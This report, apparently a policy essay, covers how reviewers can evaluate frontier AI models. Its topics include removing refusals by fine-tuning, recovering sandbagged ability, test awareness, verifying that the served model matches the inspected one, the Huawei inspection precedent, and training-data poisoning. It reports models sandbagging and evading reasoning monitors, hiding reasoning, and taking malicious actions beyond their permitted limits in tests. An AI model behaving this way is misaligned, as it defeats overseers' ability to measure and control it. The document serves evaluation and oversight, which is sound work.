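A law could list the permitted tests, forbid transfers to other agencies and require the regulator to delete the weights after the review. The developer could keep part of the decryption key, so the agency could not restart the model on its own after the review. Auditors could compare the machines' running time with the test schedule, which would expose heavy use for another purpose. They would be less likely to notice an official who asked the model one extra question during an approved session and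 left with a page of notes, unless someone outside the test team read the prompts.

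## Testing models without safeguards, training checkpoints and fine-tuned copies

Reviewers of safety cases most often need the version of a model without safeguards, which is also the version people could most easily misuse. Refusals can hide a model's abilities. Some abilities stay hidden even when the model doesn't refuse, and a reviewer may have to fine-tune a copy to find them. Earlier checkpoints can show whether a late stage of training hid something.

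### Refusal and inability

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 tasks that would help someone build a weapon. The model refuses 120, attempts the other 80 and solves 40, so the developer reports a score of 20%. The model's true ability could be anywhere from 20%, if it would have failed every task it refused, to 80% (160 of 200), if it would have solved them all. A reviewer can't assume that the model would solve half of the refused tasks, as it did with those it attempted, because developers train models to refuse the most harmful requests, and those may be harder or easier than average. Running the 120 refused tasks on a version of the model that does not refuse would give the reviewer a single score instead of a range.

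Refusals can make a large difference to a model's score. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra scored 63.33%, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, a difference of 16 questions. OpenAI uses the higher figure as an upper bound, which is the cautious choice when claiming that a model lacks a capability. However, this makes trends hard to interpret, because a model that refuses more often appears more capable. OpenAI attributed the largest jumps in its reported biology scores mostly to safety training.

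*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example from gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published. The released version scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it always refused to answer, while experts scored about 20%. After further training that removed the refusals and made the model better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

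A developer can remove a model's refusals with some extra training, without retraining it from scratch. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and the model kept its general scientific ability.

Some of the most important claims in recent system cards are about models without safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reviewer who had only the finished product, with its safeguards, could not check either judgement.

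A version that never refuses may still perform below its ability. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, training against refusals did not bring out the sandbagging models' hidden abilities. The team also warned that such training could teach a model to underperform covertly instead of refusing.

### Fine-tuning to find hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained the models to perform at full ability only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

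Fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of the lost performance on tasks that required long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Poor examples worked less well, however many the team used. Models trained on them outperformed the weaker model that had written the examples but did not regain their full ability. This could be a serious limitation for frontier models, because people cannot write correct examples for tasks that no human can do. Reinforcement learning can sometimes make up for the lack of good examples if testers can at least recognise a good answer.

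The training examples may also have to come from the subject on which the model is underperforming. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one group of problems restored performance on others, even when different passwords protected them. Taylor and colleagues found that training on tasks where a model was not underperforming did not improve its performance on tasks where it was. The results probably differ because Greenblatt's models hid their ability on all the problems, while Taylor's hid it only on some. A reviewer who suspects a model of underperforming selectively on weapons questions may therefore need correct answers to weapons questions, which are dangerous to write down.

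Newer methods might avoid this problem. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to set a few of a model's activations to the values they take when the model answers honestly. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance. An adjustment derived from grade-school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. But the right adjustment depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, which a reviewer may not know. The method also requires access to activations, which outside evaluators rarely get.

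Fine-tuning remains the usual baseline for comparing elicitation methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) targets individual components inside the model instead, but describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach and a strong one.

### Estimating the worst case

A reviewer also needs to know what attackers might achieve with methods nobody has tried yet. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether altering a model could help predict this. They took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to forget hazardous biology and attacked each in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input, and six altered the weights or activations.

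The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried an input attack that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt could extract. Here are the results for the forgetting method that scored best overall:

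| Version of the model | Score on hazardous biology questions |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 70% |
| After training to forget | 26% |
| After the best input attack | 28% |
| After the best attack on weights or activations | 66% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so a reviewer who could only send prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps. Some used biology papers, which could have taught the model something new, but so few texts are unlikely to explain a recovery of 40 percentage points. All 65 models came from one small model, so the 64-out-of-65 success rate is not a reliable estimate for frontier models. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many such attacks in one toolkit with standard scoring, which reviewers could use to run similar tests.

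Wallace and colleagues tried much harder to find the worst case. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it public and internal datasets, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges.

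The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It scored below o3 on the hacking challenges and failed every exercise in a simulated network when given no hints. Wallace and colleagues think fine-tuning barely raised the hacking scores because the original model never refused those tasks and had already been trained extensively as an agent, so there was little hidden ability to bring out.

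According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" risk threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets and better tools might have raised the scores. The results are also weak evidence about models in late 2026, since OpenAI now rates Astra's hacking ability "Critical". Other developers could still copy the method.

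### When failure is evidence of inability

Most of these experiments needed little data, from a single example to a few hundred. A reviewer should also be able to afford a short fine-tuning run if the developer hosts it. But the computing alone for a worst-case run like OpenAI's could cost more than Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire basic audit. A reviewer could run the small experiments independently and inspect the developer's training data, settings and results for the worst-case run.

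The work also takes time. Taylor's investigators had 240 hours, which is seven and a half working days for a team of four, not counting preparation. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

A failed attempt to draw out a hidden ability is stronger evidence that the ability is absent when the method was more likely to find it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer initially sees a 20% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous ability. If the method finds such abilities 95% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a failed attempt lowers that chance to about 1% (0.01 ÷ 0.81). If the method finds them only half the time, the chance falls only to 11%.

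Reviewers can estimate this success rate with password-locking. One team hides an ability in a copy of the model under review, and another tries to recover it without the password. If the second team fails, its failure to find anything in the original model is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden there. If it succeeds, the reviewer can have some confidence in its findings on the original, though an ability that a model learned to hide by itself might be harder to recover.

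Reviewers should also be wary of relying on reinforcement learning alone. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the ability.

A reviewer could reasonably treat a failed attempt as evidence of inability under these conditions:

- The model attempts almost every task.
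- The examples are correct and resemble the tasks in the test.
- The same method recovers an ability deliberately hidden in a copy.
- More examples, training and better tools no longer raise the score.
- The final score is well below the danger threshold.

If nobody can produce correct examples, or the score is still rising when time runs out, the reviewer does not know how capable the model is.

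### What checkpoints show

A reviewer runs the same tests on checkpoints saved at different points in training, looks for sudden changes in the results, and then reads the training records for the period when each change happened.

Che and colleagues' results show how useful it can be to compare versions of a model. After a model was trained to forget hazardous biology, its score on that subject fell from 70% to 26%, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 64% to 61%. A reviewer who had both versions would know that something done between them had targeted biology. Fine-tuning the later version would then show that the training had hidden most of the knowledge instead of removing it.

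Checkpoints can also show how a behavior develops. OpenAI found that Astra became much better at controlling its own chain of thought during reinforcement learning, a change it had not seen in earlier models. A model with such control could keep incriminating reasoning out of the text that monitors read. Comparing checkpoints showed roughly when the change happened, but OpenAI was still looking for the cause. It was fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded the content of the reasoning.

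OpenAI also tracked how often Astra's reasoning mentioned graders, rewards or monitors. The rate rose slightly over training and varied between datasets. OpenAI cautions that such reasoning may not remain visible as training continues. If these mentions disappeared by a late checkpoint, the model might have stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them. A reviewer with access to an earlier checkpoint would at least know that the model might still be thinking about them.

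The reviewer should choose the checkpoints. If the developer supplies only two, from before and after a long stage of training, a problem could have appeared and vanished in between.

### Test awareness, reasoning text and activations

A language model can learn to recognise a test from its training, without being programmed to do so as Volkswagen's cars were. Apollo Research encountered this problem when it tested Astra for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

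Test awareness can also make alarming results weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra took malicious actions on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly forbade it. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be simulated, these results are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. However, the institute pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

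More realistic tests help. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra complete the final step of each. Signs of test awareness appeared in 9.6% of these runs, still well above the 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed signs of awareness. This result is moderately reassuring, but the exclusion misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

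Reviewers can use a model's reasoning text to determine whether a low score reflects a refusal, confusion or deliberate failure. A transcript that reveals a problem is much stronger evidence than a clean one. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though the same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's.

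Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra solves half of the maths competition problems that take about 31 minutes, while the equivalent for Sol is about 4 minutes. Reviewers also need the raw reasoning text, because the institute found that the ordinary API provided no summary for up to 80% of the reasoning in long hacking exercises.

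A model's activations can reveal things that its output does not. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card that also covers Mythos 5, reports that analysis of the model's internals indicated that Mythos 5 internally represented some destructive actions as transgressive while taking them. But Taylor and colleagues' activation probes, which correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, also raised false alarms about harmless models that the opposing team had trained to use odd phrasing. For now, a warning from activations is a better reason to run more tests than to reject a safety case.

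### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Outside evaluators have had very different access, sometimes even to the same model:

| Model | Evaluator | Access before release | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | The model | Less than a week |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | The model, its reasoning text and other sensitive information | OpenAI had to approve the report |
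| gpt-oss (2025) | SecureBio | Biology tests, run jointly with OpenAI, on versions before and after worst-case fine-tuning | OpenAI did the fine-tuning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and reasoning text | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | A near-final checkpoint | Three days, two of them with visible reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | UK AI Security Institute | The model, with raw reasoning text in at least some tests | Too little time to test monitoring of the model as an agent |
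| Mythos 5.1 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute | None | Anthropic withheld the model |

METR said in its GPT-5 report that none of its other published reports had needed approval from a company's communications and legal team. Its later report on Sol also needed such approval.

Apollo had three days with Astra, while the EU's Code of Practice considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo also had no reasoning text for Sol, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI seems to have done all the fine-tuning in these cases. Outsiders have therefore had more chances to test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse than to check whether a cooperative model was hiding something.

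Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 is harder to interpret. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the institute could test Mythos 5 even while Anthropic restricted that model to selected American organisations. In July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests, and Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests afterwards. That may explain the refusal, but eWeek treats the question as open.

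### Developers' objections

The July incident gives developers a strong argument for caution. A person rejected the code and investigators found no real harm, but the test had run with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Charnock and colleagues also raise the possibility that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Vetting, temporary accounts and activity logs would reduce that risk, but they would not have stopped the model from acting on its own in July. Testers also need to cut the model off from real networks. Neither risk is a good reason to withhold the model from a tester who can contain it.

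A reviewer's fine-tuning data and list of successful attacks could also leak. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues published only a general description and kept the fine-tuned weights private. A reviewer can do the same and give the regulator the full details in confidence. Secrecy helps less once a developer has published a model's weights, because attackers can then run their own experiments.

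Developers can also object to the cost of preparing and serving special versions. The objection is weak for helpful-only models, which the companies already make for their own use. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 as a comparison for gpt-oss, and Anthropic tested a helpful-only model when it studied whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. Fine-tuned copies cost more because each reviewer needs a different one, but LoRA, a common technique, reduces the expense by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

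Delay is a more serious drawback. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a 20-day review could hold up a release, and that the model might change so much during it that the results no longer apply. Reviewers could start with an earlier checkpoint, develop their tests and examples on it, and repeat the most important tests on the final version. The developer would then have to leave a few days between finishing the model and releasing it.

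## Checking that the inspected system is the one in use

Testing the final version of a model helps only if customers get that version. Britain had a similar problem with telephone networks. From 2010, experts at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) read the source code of Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker, but for years they could not show that British networks ran the same code.

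### An inspection centre paid for by the manufacturer

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. At first BT managed the security risks itself, with help from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. As other operators bought Huawei equipment, the government wanted a check that covered all of them, and the centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

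Huawei owned and paid for the centre and employed its staff, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*. But the centre's main duty was to GCHQ. Staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

Parliament's intelligence committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. When it learned otherwise, it called the arrangement "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff, as the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) records. The government's national security adviser then examined the centre's independence in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He concluded that the existing arrangement was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers,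 but recommended stronger oversight.

An oversight board began work in 2014, with a GCHQ executive as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The other members were officials and representatives of network operators. GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters and mostly found minor faults. In one year, Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the centre had formally sent them to the government or the operators.

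### Matching the code to the product

Programmers write readable source code, which a program called a compiler turns into a binary, the file that the machine runs. A company could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary built from something else, on purpose or by accident. To rule this out, inspectors can build the product themselves from the source code and compare the result with the binary in use. Small differences, such as a date stamp, may be harmless, so the centre looked for binary equivalence, meaning that the two files matched apart from differences it could explain.

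The centre first tried this in 2011 but failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020). Huawei appears to have supplied the full code for British products only since 2017. In its *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board identified only one product that the centre could reliably rebuild. No British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that their networks did not have.

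The main obstacle was the way Huawei built its software. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes build machines that still held material left over from earlier builds, and compilers that could produce different binaries from the same source. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds, but each required special work. Britain's four operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and the centre had to analyse each operator's code separately.

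### Poor code and limited assurance

Even a perfect match would have shown only that inspectors were reading the right code, and much of that code was of poor quality. One release of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

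Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe versions of certain memory functions. On one circuit board that handled outside traffic, about 11% of calls to one family of these functions used unsafe versions. In some places, programmers had redefined a safe function's name so that it ran the unsafe version. A reviewer skimming the code would have thought the programmers had followed the rule.

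In 2015 the board was satisfied that the centre's work sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. From 2018 it offered only "limited assurance". The main reasons at first were that it could not trace the inspected code to the software in use and that Huawei relied on third-party components that would soon lose support. In 2019 the board also cited Huawei's poor engineering and the lack of a credible plan to improve it.

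The board reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ responsible for this work, did not believe the defects it had found came from Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) made a broader claim, announcing that the board's report confirmed there were no "backdoors" in its equipment. Inspectors cannot rule out every backdoor if they cannot match most of the source code to the installed software.

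In January 2020 the UK government decided to let operators keep using Huawei equipment within limits. That May, the United States tightened its sanctions and cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. NCSC analysts expected Huawei to redesign its products in a hurry with unfamiliar parts and tools, and thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the results. The sanctions could also have stopped Huawei from sending its own inspection centre the designs and binaries it needed. A separate company not under sanctions took over the centre in November 2020.

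The NCSC advised operators not to buy the redesigned 5G equipment. It opposed removing everything already installed, because replacing so much at once could have disrupted the networks. In October 2022 the government legally ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

American sanctions triggered the ban, but the centre's work also influenced it. Years of inspection had given the NCSC good reason to doubt that Huawei could redesign its products safely. Through the same work, the NCSC had come to know the existing equipment's defects well enough to tolerate them for a time. The public later saw less of this evidence. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published no annual report from the board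 since 2021.

### Kaspersky and Microsoft

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, offered governments a similar inspection. In September 2017 the United States ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The company then promised to open transparency centres, starting with one in Zurich in 2018. Approved visitors could read source code and the rules for detecting viruses, with help from Kaspersky's engineers. They could also rebuild the software and compare it with the published version, which HCSEC could not do for most Huawei products.

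In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from late September, from sending updates to American customers. The department was worried about what the Russian government could make the company do. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and receives updates constantly, so Kaspersky could have sent out a harmful update the day after a clean inspection. The company had offered to let outsiders verify its products and updates, but the department decided this would not remove the risk.

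Microsoft has let governments read the source code of Windows since 2003, through its Government Security Program. It later opened transparency centres, including one in Brussels. China joined the program in 2003 but still barred Windows 8 from government purchases in 2014. In 2017 Microsoft announced an edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government that let officials manage updates, control the data sent to Microsoft and use their own encryption, which reading the code had not let them do.

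It is hard to find a public case in which a visit to a transparency centre reversed a government's decision. Inspectors can examine the current code, but these governments were also worried about who would control it in the future.

### What a matching hash leaves out

A reviewer can start by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Finding two different files with the same hash should be practically impossible, so if the weights the reviewer tested and the weights on the developer's servers have the same hash, the two files are identical. The reviewer has to calculate both hashes, or watch someone do it, because a developer could copy the expected string into a report.

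This part is easier than binary equivalence, because no compiler stands between the inspected weights and the weights in use. But customers get answers from a whole service, and much of it lies outside the weights file:

| Part of the service | How behaviour can change while the weights file stays the same |
| --- | --- |
| System prompt | New standing instructions can make the model more or less willing to help |
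| Filters | The company raises a threshold, or switches a filter off for some customers |
| Tools | A model that could only write text can now browse the web or run code |
| Numerical compression | The server loads the approved file, then rounds its numbers in memory to save money |
| Routing | Some requests go to another model, or to servers with different settings |

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for about 16 hours. The company blamed instructions added by a change in the surrounding software rather than the underlying model. If so, a hash check of the weights would have found no change during that time.

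Compressing a model can affect its safety as well as its quality. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built models that behaved well at full precision but wrote insecure code once compressed with a standard method. An attacker would have to plant this behaviour deliberately, so it may be rare, but a reviewer who tests only the full-precision model would miss it.

Developers can misroute requests by accident. In August 2025, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of the model's requests. In the same period, a compiler fault sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word. Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the decline that users were reporting.

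### Signed records and hardware attestation

To cover the whole service, a developer can keep a signed record for each release that lists the routing rules and the hashes of the weights, system prompt, filter settings, tool definitions and serving software. The digital signature shows who made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true or that the servers follow it.

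Hardware attestation can supply some of the missing evidence. As with the secure enclaves described earlier, a processor signs a statement of what software it has loaded. If that software also checks the hash of the weights before using them, the statement covers the weights too. Apple has used this approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for a phone. Apple publishes the software for each release and records it in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. A user's device sends data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log.

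A frontier developer could adopt the same design, though it would have to publish, or disclose to a reviewer, much more than it does now. Attestation has two main weaknesses. It covers only one machine, so requests could still go to unattested machines unless customers' own software refuses to use them, as Apple's does. It also relies on secret keys inside the chip. The TEE.fail attack extracted such keys, which would let someone with physical access to a server forge its attestations.

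### Testing which model an API serves

A reviewer can also check the service from outside by collecting many answers from both the inspected model and the public service, then testing whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same source. Comparing single answers does not work, because models choose words partly at random and even identical weights can give slightly different results on different hardware.

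Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected a range of changes, such as compression and fine-tuning, with a median success rate of 77.4%. When they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights. If all 31 had been using those weights unchanged, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged only one or two. The test cannot show whether a difference comes from deliberate substitution, compression or a faulty setting.

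Suppose a reviewer runs such a test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate. An honest company would set off two or three false alarms a year. If the reviewer repeats each positive test on fresh answers and acts only when both are positive, that falls to about one every eight years. Requiring two positives also lowers the chance of catching a real change in any one week from 77.4% to about 60% (0.774²). If the change lasts for four weeks and the tests are independent, the chance of catching it rises to 97%. But for a subtle change that a single test catches only 10% of the time, the chance over four weeks is 4%.

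A company that wants to cheat can improve its odds of avoiding detection. Cai and colleagues (2025) found that text-only tests work poorly when a provider uses a compressed model or sends a fraction of requests to another model. Comparing output probabilities works better, but many services don't provide them. A provider could also recognise the reviewer's account and send its requests to the approved model, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests. The reviewer should therefore test from ordinary accounts that the company cannot link to the review.

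With the developer's cooperation, a reviewer can use a more sensitive method. TOPLOC, published in 2025, stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. Someone who holds the approved model can later run the same text through it and compare fingerprints. In published experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Those experiments used open models much smaller than frontier systems, so the method may be less accurate on frontier systems. The reviewer would also have to choose which answers to check, since the developer could keep fingerprints only for requests it handled properly.

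### A checklist for the reviewer

1. Get a signed record of every part of the service that can change an answer, including versions sold through cloud partners.
2. Calculate the hashes of the inspected files, and of the files on production servers that you choose at random.
3. Find out which models and settings each request can reach, and what share of traffic goes to each. Include backup systems for busy periods.
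4. Run the most important safety tests on the full service as well as on the bare model.
5. Compare the public service with the inspected model at unannounced times, from ordinary accounts.
6. Make the company keep a log of changes that it cannot edit, and report which parts of the service you could not check.

The check has to continue after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o under the same name, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Even security fixes need checking. While repairing serious flaws that the centre found in 2019, Huawei added a command that switched off other protective checks.

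A full review after every edit to a system prompt would be impractical. The US Food and Drug Administration has a useful compromise for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance, together with the tests each must pass, and does not need new approval if it keeps to the plan. A similar plan for a frontier model might look like this:

| Change | Minimum response |
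| --- | --- |
| New weights, including extra fine-tuning under the same name | Review every claim that depends on the model's abilities or conduct |
| New compression method, chips or serving software | Repeat the identity test and a sample of safety tests |
| Edited system prompt or filter | Run an agreed set of misuse tests before release; review fully if results worsen |
| New tool, such as web access or the ability to run code | Review claims about dangerous abilities again, with the tool switched on |
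| New routing rule | Confirm that every model it can reach has passed review |
| Urgent security fix | Release at once, then test the whole service within days |
| Failed identity test with no announced change | Require an explanation and the server logs; suspend reliance on the safety case if the company cannot explain the difference |

Small changes, such as twenty harmless edits to a filter, could also combine to leave a gap that no single test would reveal, so the plan should set a date for a full review even if nothing on the list has triggered one. The NCSC aimed to evaluate every relevant Huawei product at least every two years, but full reviews of a frontier model would have to be much more frequent.

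## Reviewing training data too large to read

A reviewer who has confirmed that customers get the inspected model may still not know why it behaves as it does. Part of the explanation is in its training data, which nobody can read in full. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at 0.75 words per token. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 375,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

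Some later models have used more data. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Thinking Machines trained its open model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. He found almost nothing of interest in the company's short data documentation.

### What to look for

Asking whether the data is "safe" is too vague to be useful. A safety reviewer can ask about five narrower things:

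- Dangerous technical material. If the company says it removed detailed text about biological weapons, how much is left?
- Leaked test questions. A model that has seen the questions can score well without having the ability. In a test of dangerous abilities this overstates the danger, which is the safer error. In a test of conduct it is worse, because the model may have learned which answer the testers want.
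- Planted documents. An outsider may have written text to make any model that trains on it misbehave in particular circumstances.
- Personal or unlawful content, such as medical records or images of child abuse.
- Data that shapes the model's aims. In 2025, late in the training of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes referred to details from fictional scenarios in the company's own research on deceptive models. Transcripts from that research were online and had ended up in the training data.

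### Rare documents in a random sample

Reviewers can read a random sample of the data. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, of which k are harmful. The probability that a sample of n documents includes none of the harmful ones is about (1 − k/10 billion)^n.

| Harmful documents among 10 billion | Chance that a sample of 100,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
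| 250 | 0.25% | 120 million |
| 25,000 | 22% | 1.2 million |
| 1 million | More than 99.9% | 30,000 |

Sampling is a good way to find common problems but a very poor way to find rare ones. If a dataset of 10 billion documents contains 15 trillion tokens, reading 120 million of the documents would take about 4,500 working years.

Documents that are rare in the training data can still affect a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Planting 250 documents compromised all the models to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a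 certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack.

The main experiments planted a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a certain phrase, in models far smaller than frontier models. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something more complicated, such as sabotaging code. But if the number needed stays roughly constant, sampling becomes less useful as training data grows. With ten times as many documents, a reviewer would need a sample ten times as large to have the same chance of finding one of the 250.

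### Records, filters, indexes and tracing

Provenance records list where each part of the data came from, when the company collected it, and what it removed. They let a reviewer quickly exclude whole sources and spot datasets with known problems. The records must be specific to be useful. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes most developers for naming Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version they used. Even a perfect record of sources does not show what is in the documents.

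Keyword filters need little enough computing power to run on an entire dataset, but they miss euphemisms and remove harmless text. When Google built its C4 dataset, it dropped every page that contained a word on a list of obscenities, and researchers later found that this had disproportionately removed text about gay and lesbian people. Classifiers, which are models that learn from labelled examples, can recognise a dangerous passage that uses none of the listed words. OpenAI used safety classifiers and filters for personal information on the training data for GPT-5.5. A classifier can still miss material unlike its examples, and a planted document may look ordinary.

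Filters work better when a reviewer combines them with sampling. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier flags 10 million of the 10 billion documents, including 225 of the 250 harmful ones. The reviewer would need to read about 133,000 flagged documents for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, instead of 120 million from the whole corpus. To estimate what the classifier misses, the reviewer can add known harmful documents to a separate copy of the data and count how many the classifier flags.

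For known illegal images, matching against a list of hashes is more effective than either. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used this method to find more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse through LAION-5B, a dataset of almost 6 billion links to images. A random sample would have needed about 17 million images for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a hash list contains only images that somebody has already identified.

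A searchable index records where each string of words occurs in the data. Infini-gram, which academic researchers released in 2024, can count how often a phrase occurs in 5 trillion tokens in a fraction of a second. This kind of search works well for finding leaked test questions in their original wording, but not for paraphrases or translations. In 2023, researchers showed that a 13-billion-parameter model could match GPT-4 on standard tests after training on reworded test questions that ordinary text matching did not detect.

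Tracing starts with a model's output and looks for the training documents that led to it. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes seconds to find training documents that share long phrases with an answer. It works on the institute's own models, whose training data is public. A shared phrase does not prove that the document caused the answer, so other methods estimate how the answer would change if a document had counted for more in training. Anthropic tested such a method in 2023 on models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share the answer's ideas rather than its wording, so text matching would have missed many of them.

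Tracing can find the cause of a behaviour only after someone has seen it, so it is most useful once testing has raised a suspicion. Access to training data helped investigators in the hidden-objective auditing game described earlier.

### What China's pass rates prove

China has detailed rules for sampling training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 as national standard GB/T 45654-2025. It requires companies to filter all training data before use, and its appendix describes how an assessor can check the result:

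| Check | Minimum sample | Needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People read or view the data | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
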